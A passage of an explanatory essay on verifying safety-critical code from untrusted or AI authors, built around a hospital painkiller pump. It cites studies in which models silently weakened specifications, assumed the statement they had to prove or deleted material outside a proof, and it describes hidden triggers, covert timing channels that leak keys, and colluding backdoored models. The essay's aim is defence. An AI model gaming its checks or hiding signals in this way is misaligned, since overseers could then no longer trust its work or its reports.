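The compiler test relies on different compilers making different mistakes. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output for one of their test programs. Switching off optimisation doesn't avoid every compiler bug, since 23 of the bugs they found in the compilers GCC and LLVM appeared even with it off.

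The last test comes from Fonseca and colleagues, who found that IronFleet's build tool stopped reading Dafny's output after the error count, so it missed the next line, which reported that the solver had crashed. The package also included libraries that prevented the solver from starting. Together these faults made the tool approve every program, even one that asserted `false`. An author who could make the solver crash would get the same result.

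### Test the finished program

The hospital should fuzz the exact program file that it will install. Fuzzing a build with extra memory checks exposes more faults, as it did for lean-zip, but that build is a different program, so the hospital should test both. The fuzzer should control everything the pump receives: button presses, clock readings, stored log entries and messages from the network.

Tests can also find faults that don't cause a crash. Because P1 is formal, the test system can add up the doses the motor receives in every 60-minute period and report any total above 10. This tests P1 on the whole device, including the parts the proof leaves out.

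The connections between proved and unproved code need their own tests. Verdi's server, for instance, relied on a single call to the operating system returning a whole request. It usually does, so ordinary tests may never reveal the mistake. A test tool can stand in for the operating system and produce every awkward result that the system's documentation allows, such as returning half a message, delivering a message twice, or reporting that no memory is left. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that works this way and also tests specifications and verifiers. It detected 13 of the 16 bugs they had found, but they designed it after finding them, so it would probably catch a smaller share in a new system.

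These methods work on accidental faults. Random inputs, like those in Cedar's nightly tests, will almost never hit a trigger that a hostile author has hidden, and unproved code is the easiest place to hide one. The connecting code and specifications in the three distributed systems typically came to a few hundred lines, which one person can write or read closely. The hospital should write the pump's connecting code itself or require proofs for it too.

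### What a verified compiler takes off the list

*Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a control platform for nuclear plants that uses CompCert to compile its generated C code. Rocq rechecks CompCert's proof whenever someone builds the compiler from source, and the platform avoids CompCert's unproved extensions.

According to *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022), CompCert's guarantee holds only if the source program never does anything that C leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. A proof that the code has no run-time errors helps to meet this condition.

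A verified compiler also brings assumptions of its own. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) lists those behind CompCert:

- the logic of Rocq, and the tools that turn the compiler's Rocq code into a running program;
- the formal definition of C;
- the parts of the front end that still have no proof;
- the step that expands some instructions into final assembly code;
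- agreement with other compilers about how functions pass data to one another, since the libraries may come from those compilers.

The linker, which joins the compiled pieces into one program, runs after CompCert and needs its own entry on the list. Replacing an ordinary compiler with CompCert still seems well worth it, given how much their results differed when tested with Csmith.

*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* describes a verifier that trusts the ordinary compiler Clang, partly because CompCert once lacked support for many of the processors the verifier's users needed. CompCert has since added support for some of them, and the researchers plan to try it again. The verifier checks generated code that uses only a well-understood part of C, so a compiler bug is less likely to matter.

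Some projects avoid the compiler of their proof language. According to Lean FRO, SampCert, a library that protects privacy in published statistics, has its own program for extracting code from Lean. Its users no longer have to trust Lean's compiler, but they do have to trust the extraction program. Another option is to write fast machine code and prove it equivalent to the Lean version. Proofs about machine code are well established in cryptography. ImperialViolet tried this approach with a formal model of Arm processors and several language models. It worked for tiny functions, but a small example from the Arm model's own developers ran out of memory.

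A proof can also cover parts of the runtime. The proof of CakeML, a verified compiler for a language related to OCaml, includes the memory manager. Such a proof would address the kind of fault Gopinathan found in Lean, but input and output still pass through ordinary code and the operating system.

### Physical assumptions

No proof about software can remove the assumptions about the physical pump. P1 limits the units of drug that reach the patient, but the program controls only the motor, so the proof must assume that each motor step delivers a fixed volume.

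Suppose the pump pushes the drug out of a syringe, and a nurse fits one whose inner diameter is 10% larger than the model assumes. Each motor step moves the plunger the same distance, but the volume delivered is proportional to the square of the diameter (1.1² = 1.21), so the patient receives 12.1 units when the program counts 10. The proof of P1 is still valid for the model, and fuzzing the software wouldn't reveal the error because every command to the motor is correct.

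A sensor that recognises the syringe would help, but the proof would then assume that the sensor identifies it correctly. Engineers can state these assumptions more exactly, for example by setting an upper bound on the volume per step for each syringe size and proving P1 for that bound. Only measurement can show whether the bound is true. The hospital should weigh the fluid the pump delivers with every type of syringe it approves, and repeat the test when a supplier changes a syringe's design.

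## Limiting what the specification leaves open

Suppose the hospital has a sound proof of P3, so every dose is the smaller of the request and what remains under the limit. The author still controls everything else the program does. The program can add hidden data to the log, or leave out refused requests, which P3 doesn't require it to record. It can send messages if the pump has a network connection. It can take so much memory that the alarm program on the same processor stops working. The author can also choose exactly when the motor starts.

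### Ten bits in a dose

Taken literally, P3 requires each dose to happen at the same moment as the request. No real pump can do that, so the hospital has to allow a delay. If the motor may start in any of the 1,000 milliseconds after a request, the author can write code that encodes a message in the choice of millisecond. Each dose can then convey log₂(1000) ≈ 9.97 bits, so thirteen doses would be enough to reveal a 128-bit key for the hospital network.

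This is a covert channel, a way to pass information through something not meant for communication. The receiver could be a phone near the bed that records the sound of the motor. If the phone can only distinguish times at least 10 milliseconds apart, there are 100 usable slots and each dose carries 6.6 bits, so the key takes 20 doses instead of 13. Noise slows the leak but doesn't stop it, and every dose is still correct.

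A fixed schedule removes the controller's choice of when the motor starts. The controller supplies the amount, and a separate timer starts the motor exactly 1,000 milliseconds after the request. Because only one start time is possible, it carries log₂(1) = 0 bits. The drawback is that the patient always waits a full second, even if the calculation took 5 milliseconds.

The timer has to be outside the author's control, and the hospital must decide what happens if no amount arrives in time. If the pump skipped that dose, the author could send one bit per request by answering late or on time. It is safer to treat a late answer as a fault that takes the controller out of service, so the author can use the signal only once.

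### One permitted output for each input

The hospital can apply the same idea to everything an outsider might observe, so that the author has no choices left in which to hide anything. P3 already allows only one dose per request. The specification could also require one log entry per request in a fixed format, and one 64-byte status message per minute with every field determined by the log.

Secrecy also becomes easier to check. Noninterference, the rule that secrets must not affect what an outsider can observe, normally has to be proved for each program separately. But if the specification fixes every observable output, all programs that meet it reveal the same information, so the hospital can check for leaks by examining the specification. For example, if the specification requires the status message to include the amount remaining under the limit, every correct program reveals how much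 painkiller the patient has used.

A tighter specification is longer and gives honest authors less freedom. For example, it could rule out a faster method that writes log entries in a different order. Random numbers need special treatment because nobody can fix them in advance. The hospital should generate them itself and pass them to the program as inputs, so that the author can't put part of a key in them.

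The platform a program runs on may still leave some choices open. WebAssembly is a compact program format that compilers for many languages can produce. According to the release announcement from WebAssembly (2025), version 3.0 added vector instructions whose results may vary between implementations in certain edge cases. It also added a deterministic profile, a restricted version of the language without such variation. WebAssembly's *Profiles* makes an exception for requests for more memory, which can still sometimes succeed and sometimes fail because the machine may have run out. No specification of this sort covers power consumption or heat, and an attacker with the right equipment can measure both.

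### Taking abilities away

A program can't send data if none of the functions it can call send data. A WebAssembly program has its own memory and reaches the outside world only through functions that its host supplies. The Bytecode Alliance's *Introduction* to the Wasmtime runtime describes WASI, a standard interface that offers files, networking, clocks and random numbers. The hospital needs to supply only functions that read the button, propose a dose and add a log entry, and it can cap the program's memory. These limits block network access and protect the alarm program without any proof about the author's code.

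The eBPF analyser in Linux and the capability types of Odersky and colleagues restrict programs by checking them before they run. Such checks add little or nothing to the running time, but they reject some harmless programs. In *Return of the Theorem*, Meijer (2026) recommends checking AI-written code this way and argues that the programming language must make such checks possible. He considers Python unsuitable because importing a library runs code, which could change what addition does. In his own language, a plan for selling cars amounts to a table of customers, models and prices. A solver then looks for a row that the plan allows and the business rules forbid, such as one that sells a car for $1.

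Chromium's *Deterministic execution* points out that nobody can generally stop a program from writing to covert channels, but that denying it every source of non-determinism stops it from reading them. Its example is a text editor that, under this restriction, can't receive new instructions from its creator. The clock needs particular care because a program can use it to detect a signal that someone sends by slowing the machine down.

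The pump controller can satisfy P3, which refers to the past hour, without access to a clock if the host gives it the amount and age of each recent dose at each request. The host can round the ages down to whole minutes, because an age is below 60 minutes exactly when the rounded age is below 60. The controller then has no access to the date, so it can't be programmed to start misbehaving on a particular day, but it can still be programmed to count requests and start at the hundredth.

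Withholding abilities from a program slows it somewhat. A host must also be able to interrupt a program that never returns, and Wasmtime has two ways to do this. Bytecode Alliance's *Interrupting Wasm Execution* reports a slowdown of about 10% for interruption by elapsed time. With this method, the same program may stop at different points on different runs, even with the same input, which brings back the non-determinism the hospital was trying to remove. The other method gives the program a fixed budget of instructions. It is repeatable but slower, which is acceptable for a pump.

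The greater danger is a flaw in the sandbox itself. On 9 April 2026, Wasmtime's developers fixed 12 security flaws, three times as many as they announced in all of 2025. Two were critical and could let a program escape the sandbox. Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) reports that the team found 11 of the 12 itself in a three-week search using language models. An untrusted author could run the same search and keep the results secret.

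One of the critical flaws was in machine-code generation rules that researchers had formally verified. The developers had changed the rules in version 32, but nobody had updated the formal model to match. Once the model was updated, verification immediately found the flaw. An acceptor who relies on a verified sandbox should therefore check which version the proof covers.

### What a monitor can enforce

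A sandbox that lets the controller propose doses will pass on a dose of 100 units as readily as a dose of 1. If the controller has no proof, perhaps because the hospital had to accept it in Python, a runtime monitor can stand between it and the motor. For P1, the monitor is very short:

```
when the controller proposes a dose at time now:
    forget recorded doses with time <= now - 60
    if sum of recorded doses + dose <= 10:
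        record (now, dose) and start the motor
    else:
        block the dose and sound the alarm
```

If this program is correct and every motor command goes through it, P1 holds whatever the controller does.

Not every requirement can work this way. *Enforceable Security Policies* by Schneider (2000) analyses mechanisms that follow a program's steps and stop it just before a violation. Such a mechanism can enforce a policy only if:

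1. the policy judges each run by itself;
2. nothing that happens later can repair a run that has broken the policy;
3. every violation shows after a finite number of steps.

Together these conditions describe safety properties, so P1 and P2 qualify, but liveness properties such as "every request eventually gets an answer" do not.

Some safety properties can't be enforced by stopping the program either. If the pump must respond within two seconds, a monitor can stop the controller, but the deadline will still pass. Schneider observes that the same limit expressed in program steps would be enforceable, since a stopped program takes no more steps. A monitor that can also act on its own could do more to enforce the original rule, by displaying a refusal just before the two seconds are up.

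Information flow fails the first condition. Suppose the motor starts 417 milliseconds after a request. That delay might be the time the calculation took, or it might encode part of a key. Telling which requires knowing when the motor would have started with a different key, and the monitor observes only the actual run.

Blocking runs can even create a leak. Suppose a pump sends a random 0 or 1 each minute, which reveals nothing about the patient. If a monitor blocks every 0 after the patient has pressed a button, anyone who receives a 0 knows that she hasn't pressed it yet. Removing runs never breaks a safety property, but it can break noninterference. Schneider concludes that monitors described as protection against information leaks actually enforce a stricter rule that implies secrecy. The motor's fixed schedule is such a rule, and a monitor can check it from a single run by confirming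 that the motor started at exactly 1,000 milliseconds.

Strict rules have their own risk, since a monitor that blocks every dose enforces P1 perfectly and turns any controller into Idle.

Schneider's analysis also assumes that the monitor receives every relevant action and that the program can't tamper with it. A second route to the motor, such as a maintenance command, would bypass the six lines above. The hospital can put the monitor on a separate chip wired between the controller and the motor. The University of Illinois' *Attack-Resilient Simplex (ARSimplex) Architecture for Autopilot System* takes a cheaper approach, running the ordinary control software and the secure part in two isolated environments on one processor.

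### Adding a fallback controller

Blocking a command is enough for P1, because a stopped motor never delivers too much. It isn't enough for an aircraft, which can't just stop in flight. In the Simplex architecture, a complex, unverified controller does the normal work, and a simple, verified one takes over when safety is at risk. Slides from Purdue University give the example of the Boeing 777, in which a controller based on the older 747 backs up a sophisticated new one.

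Aviation engineers use the broader term run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision without needing a model of why the pilot was flying that way, then levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

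*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) states the switching rule as a formula. Let u_des be the command from the main controller, u_b the fallback's command, and C_S the set of safe states. The command that reaches the machine is

u_act = u_des if the predicted next state is in C_S, and u_b otherwise.

Choosing C_S is the difficult part. It must contain only states from which the fallback can keep the system within its limits. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit the wall yet, but braking can't prevent the crash. If a pump's motor delivers up to 0.2 units after a command to stop, P1 still holds at a total of 9.9 units, but a stop command can no longer guarantee it, so the monitor has to act by 9.8.

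Proving the monitor and the fallback usually takes much less work than proving the main controller, because they only have to be safe, not perform well. Hobbs and colleagues note that this proof gets no harder as the main controller grows and still holds after any change to that controller. A hospital that buys a controller of 50,000 lines could leave it unproved and prove P1 for six lines plus the hardware connection.

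A monitor no longer saves work when the property describes nearly everything the program does. A monitor for P3 must compute the correct dose itself to compare it with the proposed one. If it can do that in time, the hospital could connect it to the motor and remove the controller. Monitors for exact results are useful when checking an answer takes much less work than finding it, as with a completed Sudoku.

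Even the fallback may not need a proof. In the original Simplex design, the acceptor has to trust both the fallback controller and the module that switches to it. Mehmood (2021) describes a version with an unverified fallback that supplies a sequence of commands instead of one. The switching module checks at run time that the sequence is safe before relying on it. The acceptor still has to trust that module and its model of the machine, but not the fallback.

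### When there is no safe action left

Now suppose a different drug maintains the patient's blood pressure, and she needs between 1 and 10 units in every hour. Stopping the motor is no longer safe. A fallback that delivers a steady 1 unit per hour would be safe, as long as the syringe isn't empty.

An untrusted controller can obey one limit in a way that makes another impossible to meet. Suppose a syringe pump must deliver at least 1 unit an hour, its syringe holds 40 units, and a nurse replaces the syringe every 12 hours. If the controller delivers 10 units an hour, which is within the upper limit, the monitor for that limit approves every dose, and the syringe is empty after four hours. For the next eight hours, no command to the motor can meet the lower limit, and the pump can only sound an alarm. To prevent this, the monitor has to track the remaining supply and block any dose that would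 leave less than 1 unit for each hour until the next change.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) addresses the same weakness in vehicles. Most earlier filters check whether a command would cause a collision or take the car off the road, but a series of individually safe commands can still leave the car unable to finish its journey. The framework also checks whether a command leaves enough of the budget to reach the remaining checkpoints.

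Physical damage can also leave a system without a safe action. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn that a physical failure may change how a system responds, so that a fallback designed for the intact machine no longer works. If the pump's tube is blocked, the fallback dose of one unit per hour never reaches the patient. In other cases, the monitor can't determine which action is safe. Low blood pressure might require more of one drug or less of another, and a record of past doses isn't enough to decide between them.

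The main controller can also trigger the fallback on purpose by proposing an excessive dose at every request. The acceptor judges an untrusted author by the worst program it could have submitted, so the hospital should ask whether patients would be adequately treated if the fallback ran all the time. They may be if they need the painkiller for only a few hours. Hobbs and colleagues likewise see run-time assurance as a supplement to some confidence in the main controller, not a replacement for it.

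### Several independent versions

The hospital could instead order three controllers from three authors, run them side by side and use the answer that at least two of them give. This can catch faults in parts of the program that nobody has specified, such as the layout of the log. Correct programs must agree for this to work, so the task description must leave little open to choice. Running three versions also takes three times the processing, and the method works well only if they fail on different inputs.

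Independently written versions of a program often fail on the same inputs. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same missile-defence program without consulting one another, then ran the programs on a million random inputs. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than chance would explain.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. The 69 attempts used combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the original screening of 200 tests. On a million inputs, 27 of these 48 programs never failed. But two or more of the 48 failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times if their failures had been independent.

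Most of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. The task was to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest circle containing them, which has the triangle's longest side as its diameter. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems.

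Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 groups of three, and the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups. This somewhat overstates the benefit of voting, because one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the single-program average, which would be about 173 without it. The share with no failures rose more modestly, from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups.

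A broader experiment found a smaller benefit. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 contest problems in five languages and discarded programs that failed basic tests. A vote among five of the remaining programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from one model, the share was 24%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Failures coincided even more on extreme inputs, which are often the dangerous ones. Many of the models were small or old, but for voting to work as intended, better models would have to make fewer shared mistakes, not just fewer mistakes overall.

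All these failures were accidental. Three copies of a hostile model can fail together by design, without communicating, if each reacts to the same rare input. Using models from different developers makes this harder, but it may not help if someone has poisoned data that all of them were trained on.

The hospital could always deliver the smallest of the three proposed doses instead of following the majority. An overdose would then require all three programs to propose too much, but any one of them could withhold the drug by proposing 0. For dose limits, a proof of the six-line monitor gives more protection than either rule, because it holds even if all three authors collude. Comparing the programs' outputs is more useful for the log and the status messages, where the hospital may have no proof and can hold back a message while an engineer finds out why the programs disagree.

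## Verifying code again after an AI has changed it

The hospital will eventually have to change its approved pump controller. It may find a fault, want the code in another language or move to a newer verifier, and it will probably ask an AI to make the change. The hospital must then decide how much of its earlier evidence still holds, which depends on what the AI edited.

| What the AI edited | What the hospital can accept automatically | What a person still has to judge |
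|---|---|---|
| Only the proof | Any proof that passes the full checking procedure | Nothing, if the code and the specification are identical |
| The code, and usually its proof | That the new code meets the old specification | Everything the specification leaves open |
| The specification | Nothing | Whether the new version is what the owner wants |

If only the proof changes, the pump runs the same program as before, so a mistake in the proof can't affect the patient. Changing the code is riskier. If the specification is just P1 and the hospital asks an AI to correct some text on the display, the AI could replace Trim with Surge in the same edit and supply a valid proof of P1. Whatever the hospital had learned by reading and testing Trim would no longer apply. If the specification itself changes, a checker can't establish that the change is acceptable, because it also accepts correct proofs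 of weaker specifications.

A tool should separate changes to the code from changes to the proof annotations, since the AI's description of its own edits is unverified. In Dafny and SPARK, the annotations are mixed in with the code, so the tool has to remove them and compare the remaining code before and after the edit. *DafnyPro* (2026) describes a check that does this. In one of its examples, a model that only had to add loop invariants also changed a variable's starting value from `a+1` to `a`.

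### Proving that nothing else has changed

Relational verification compares two programs with each other instead of comparing one program with a specification. The hospital names a set D of inputs on which the behaviour may change. The author then proves that the old and new versions agree on every other input:

∀x ∉ D: old(x) = new(x)

Here are two versions of a function that determines a dose. The argument `used` is the number of units delivered in the past hour, which is never negative.

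```
int dose_old(int request, int used) {
  int left = 10 - used;
  return request < left ? request : left;
}

int dose_new(int request, int used) {
  int left = used < 10 ? 10 - used : 0;
  return request < left ? request : left;
}
```

If a clinician has given an extra dose by hand, `used` may be 12. For a request of 5 units, the old version then returns −2, which makes no sense as a dose. The new version returns 0. The hospital wants a change only where `used` exceeds 10, so the proof obligation is:

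for every request, and every `used` from 0 to 10, dose_old(request, used) = dose_new(request, used).

Both versions set `left` to 10 − `used` if `used` is below 10, and to 0 if `used` is 10. The last line is the same in both, so the results agree. An automated verifier can prove this by self-composition, using the old version in place of the program's copy.

The method doesn't require anyone to specify the correct dose, so it also works on old code that has no specification. But it preserves the old version's faults. For a request of −3, both functions return −3, and the proof succeeds. The proof would even fail for a new version that refused negative requests, unless the hospital added those requests to D.

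The proof does not restrict what the code does inside D, so a version that delivered 100 units whenever `used` was above 10 would also pass. The hospital should therefore choose D before it receives the new code, keep it small, and require an ordinary property there, in this case that the function never returns more than 0.

The permitted change can also be limited to part of the output. *Partial Contracts Suffice* describes a function that should shrink a box's width and height by 2. The old version shrinks only the width, and the new one shrinks both. A comparison of the whole box would report the correction as a difference, even though the correction can't affect a caller that reads only the width.

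In the paper's tool, a language model writes a contract that specifies the width but not the height. A model checker confirms that the old function meets the contract, then checks that the new function's width agrees with every result the contract allows. A bad contract can make one of these checks fail, but it can't produce a false proof.

On 272 pairs of C programs, a basic version of the tool without contracts reached a verdict on 70 and never declared two different programs equivalent. Contracts raised the number of verdicts to between 102 and 106, depending on the model, but at least two-thirds of the additional verdicts were false alarms. One run with contracts declared a pair equivalent that the benchmark lists as different. It did so because the two versions agree on every input for which the old one finishes.

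That case points to a weakness an untrusted author could exploit. The method compares only runs that finish, so a new version that hangs where the old one gave an answer can pass, and so the hospital also needs a proof of termination.

Comparing returned values also misses other effects. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which covers fixes for real software issues, describes two fixes whose effects appeared only in processes, files or the order of events, none of which its verifier models. The hospital's limits on effects therefore have to apply to the new version as strictly as they did to the old one.

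### Translating into another language

A translation changes every line of a program and should change none of its behaviour, so D is empty. Many organisations want to translate C into Rust because Rust prevents most memory errors. The usual requirement is refinement, which means that everything the new program can do, the old one could do as well:

B(new) ⊆ B(old)

If the old program has been proved to satisfy specification S, then B(new) ⊆ B(old) ⊆ S, so the new program also satisfies S and needs no separate proof. The same reasoning applies to an optimised version of a verified program, such as a faster lean-zip.

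Refinement doesn't preserve secrecy, because a program that reveals a secret can refine one that doesn't, as in Clarkson and Schneider's example of the secret bit. The hospital should prove noninterference again, or require the two programs to have the same set of behaviours.

Most AI translation systems only test whether the original and translated code agree. *Heimdall* (2026), which translates eBPF programs from C to Rust and checks their equivalence symbolically, found that all but one of the earlier systems it reviewed relied on fuzzing or generated tests. The exception, VERT, uses bounded model checking. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) uses fuzzing in its translator but describes fuzzing as a weak check.

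*C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (Kim, Ryu and Hong, 2026) presents R2C2, a tool that proves refinement for runs of any length. Because no formal semantics describes C and Rust in the same terms, R2C2 compiles the C program and its Rust translation to LLVM IR, an intermediate language shared by C and Rust compilers, and compares them there. AI agents write the proof, and Rocq checks it.

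The researchers had GPT-6 Sol translate 519 C programs averaging 13 lines. R2C2 proved 486 of the translations correct, produced counterexamples for 26, and failed on the other seven, which used unsupported features. Each translation it could settle took an average of 23 minutes and cost an average of $2.91.

Only three of those counterexamples were genuine. In one, the C program stores the length of a string in a 32-bit integer, so it records a string of 2³² + 3 characters as having length 3 and processes only three characters. The Rust version continues through the string and crashes. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include a string of more than four billion characters. VERT found none of the three errors, and it reported 120 false counterexamples for translations that R2C2 had proved correct.

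Larger programs take much longer. For a 312-line image library, the agent needed 12.6 hours to prove the function that reads files and 7.0 hours to prove the one that writes them. Whoever accepts the code must also trust the formal description of LLVM IR and the descriptions of about a hundred library functions and built-in operations.

Refinement leaves an untrusted translator some freedom. If the C program has undefined behaviour on some input, B(old) includes every possible behaviour for that input, so the translation may do anything there. As with CompCert, the hospital should first prove that the C program has no run-time errors on any input it can receive. It should also correct known faults before or after the translation, since a faithful translation of `dose_old` still returns negative doses.

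### Repairing proofs

In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Quentin Ochem, chief product officer at AdaCore, describes a case from May 2026 in which the latest prover could no longer complete proofs he had done in SPARK seven years earlier. The proofs covered operations that move data between memory buffers. Ochem knew how to repair them, but he expected the repairs to take several days and kept postponing them.

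He gave an AI agent the code, the tools, his original blog post and a few hints, and the agent repaired the proofs in about an hour. He then had the agent make the proofs easier for the prover, which reduced the effort setting from level 4 to level 2 and the time limit from 600 seconds to 120. Proofs that need less searching are probably also less likely to break at the next update.

AdaCore develops SPARK, so this is a vendor's account of one success. The code's annotations also already contained much of the reasoning. The edits are public, so anyone can check whether the agent changed more than the proof.

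Proofs also break when someone reorganises the code without changing what it does. In *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, Mandiga and Li (2026) made 458 reorganised variants of programs from *VERINA*. They used Lean to prove each variant equal to its original, then ran the old proofs on the new code.

When a change moved code into a new helper function, only 4.3% of the benchmark's own proofs still worked on average, compared with 13.3% to 26.8% of proofs by three specialised models. Changing a single name repaired 51 of the 54 broken benchmark proofs that qualified for this repair, and 58 of the 85 by the models. The programs were mostly very short, but the result suggests that a broken proof is weak evidence of a fault in the new code.

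An acceptor may not need to repair the old proof. Once Lean has proved that the new function equals the old one for every input, any theorem about the old function's results also holds for the new one. Mandiga and Li's automatic script proved equality for 458 of the 532 variants it tried. Most of its failures involved recursive functions, which need a longer proof.

In *CAPRI*, Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026) measured how often an AI changes more than it should when repairing a proof. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol twelve broken Isabelle proofs and tried five procedures three times on each, for 180 runs in total. Isabelle accepted the final result in 144 runs, of which 138 were valid repairs. In the other six, the model had changed text it was supposed to leave alone. Once it assumed the statement it had to prove, and five times it deleted material outside the proof.

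Isabelle correctly accepted all six, because it checks only the files it receives. Woodcock and colleagues therefore accept a repair only if it builds and stays within a written edit contract. A separate program compares everything outside the permitted region with the original byte by byte, confirms that the target theorem still exists, and searches for forbidden commands, such as those that skip a proof.

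Letting the model return only the body of the proof is safer still. This produced 29 valid repairs in 36 runs and no violations, while the corresponding procedure with access to the whole file produced 31 valid repairs and three violations. Avoiding the violations seems worth losing two repairs, since a failed repair leaves the hospital with its old theorem, but a false success may leave it with a worthless one. The twelve proofs came from the researchers' own projects, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere.

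### Controlling changes to the specification

An AI may weaken a specification while doing other work. Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, found that a model silently altered statements to make them easier to prove, and considered this its most worrying behaviour. *Specula* (2026) warns that an agent rewarded for making a TLA+ model match recorded runs may weaken the invariants to produce a match.

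Over many edits, the result can drift far from the original request. *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026) describes a project on a two-tank control system that began with nine files of definitions and theorem statements. The history of the AI's proof work contains 23 stable states and 36 broken ones. Isabelle accepted the resulting theory, but the theory no longer fully matched the original task.

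Drift can happen even if a person approves every step. Consider three edits to the pump's specification:

1. Nurses must be able to give extra doses in an emergency, so P1 no longer counts doses that a clinician requests.
2. The nurses start using tablets, so every request that arrives over the network counts as a clinician's.
3. Some requests get lost, so the controller may send requests over the network again.

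Each edit has a sensible reason, but after the third, the controller can send itself a request for 100 units, and the dose doesn't count under P1.

The hospital's first safeguard is separate ownership. As with the original program, the AI can't edit the specification or its definitions, and may only propose changes to their owner. The owner's approval should apply to one exact version of the specification, including its definitions. *ProofPatch* (2026) records reviews of Lean statements as receipts and tracks which reviews remain valid as the files change.

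Next, the hospital can require a proof that the new specification implies the old one, so that S_new ⊆ S_old. The first edit fails this test. A solver can produce a run in which the patient receives 10 units at her own request and 5 more from a nurse within the same hour, and the hospital can show that run to a clinician. For a contract, the test must count every result as permitted when the precondition is false, so that an edit that narrows the precondition also fails. Each version also needs its own copy of the definitions, because otherwise the test would miss a change to the definition of "units delivered in the past hour".

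The comparison tool in *Partial Contracts Suffice* tests whether each contract implies the other and gives a counterexample for each failure. In one experiment, it couldn't handle about 40% of the comparisons because those contracts used quantifiers or pointers. If a tool can't decide, the hospital should treat the edit as a weakening.

If each new specification implies the one before it, the last implies the first, so a series of edits that all pass this check can't weaken the original. The specification can weaken only when somebody approves an exception. The hospital should compare each proposal with the original specification as well as the latest one, so that whoever reviews the third edit learns that the pump could now deliver 100 units.

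The test can reject an edit automatically, but a person must still approve the edits that pass. For example, changing the limit in P1 from 10 to 0 passes the test because it makes the specification stricter, but then only a pump that never delivers anything can satisfy it.

Finally, the hospital repeats its weakness tests after every change, including the trivial programs and the mutants. It can keep Surge and every other bad program it has found, and check that the new specification still rejects all those that the old one did. This collection wouldn't expose the third edit, because Surge as written doesn't use the network and would still violate P1. Someone who knows that the controller can now send requests would be much more likely to expose the edit by searching again for the worst program.

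## Deciding whether the evidence suffices for a safety-critical system

A medical device such as the pump usually needs approval from a regulator as well as from the hospital. Regulators already have detailed rules about evidence for software, though most of these rules predate AI authors. Aviation's rules are a good place to start because they set out which tests a proof can replace.

### What a proof can replace in aviation

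Aviation authorities judge software by DO-178C, a 2011 standard that lists objectives developers must meet. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, counts 71 objectives, 43 of them about verification, and says fewer apply to less critical software. A supplement on formal methods, DO-333, lets developers meet some verification objectives by proof. According to Joyce's *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), the general test is that formal evidence must be "at least as good as" the conventional approach.

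Airbus was replacing some tests with proofs before DO-333 existed. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) describes its method, called unit proof, which is used for parts of the software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military aircraft. During design, an engineer writes a formal contract for each C function. Once the function is written, a tool tries to prove that it meets the contract. If the proof succeeds, it replaces the function's unit tests. Airbus still tests how the functions work together, because its requirements for the whole program are in ordinary language, and these tests also cover timing and hardware. Because the proof applies to the C source code, engineers also examine the compiler's output to confirm that the proved property still holds in the machine code.

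Developers who rely on tests must also measure which parts of the code the tests run. Code that no test reaches may point to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that nobody asked for. A proof doesn't run anything, so DO-333 substitutes four checks:

- Every requirement has a proof, and somebody has justified each assumption behind it.
- The requirements are complete, so they specify an output for every input condition and the input conditions for every output.
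- Data flows only from the intended inputs to the intended outputs.
- Every piece of code traces to a requirement.

P1 fails the completeness check because it doesn't determine the dose, whereas P3 passes. But Moy and Ledinot concede that formal methods can't detect every missing requirement. For example, a set of requirements about doses could pass the check even if everyone had forgotten to include a requirement for the alarm.

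For code that traces to no requirement, DO-333 calls for a review or a non-formal analysis. At Airbus, an independent reviewer looks only for unreachable code, on the grounds that complete contracts and proofs already determine how reachable code can affect each function's results. That reasoning holds for results even if the author is untrusted, but it doesn't cover the author's other choices, such as the millisecond at which a motor starts, so a reviewer of AI-written code has to read the reachable code too.

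### Factories, cars and medical devices

IEC 61508 governs safety-related control systems in industry, and ISO 26262 is its counterpart for cars. Analog Devices' *Desirable properties of software* explains that IEC 61508 calls for developers to systematically build up evidence that the software has the properties safety requires, rather than treating software safety as a single verification step.

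In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2025) counts more than 50 documentation requirements in the software part of IEC 61508. Asked whether code from a language model can satisfy IEC 61508, DO-178C or ISO 26262, he says the quick answer is "no". As far as he knows, none of these standards provides for such code. He writes that a model might claim to have produced all the documents, but no human would take the claim seriously.

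His objection is strong when the author supplies its own evidence, but weaker when people write the requirements and keep the records, and an independent tool checks the code. A proof can then fill some of the entries under verification, though it can't show that anyone analysed the hazards or trained the nurses.

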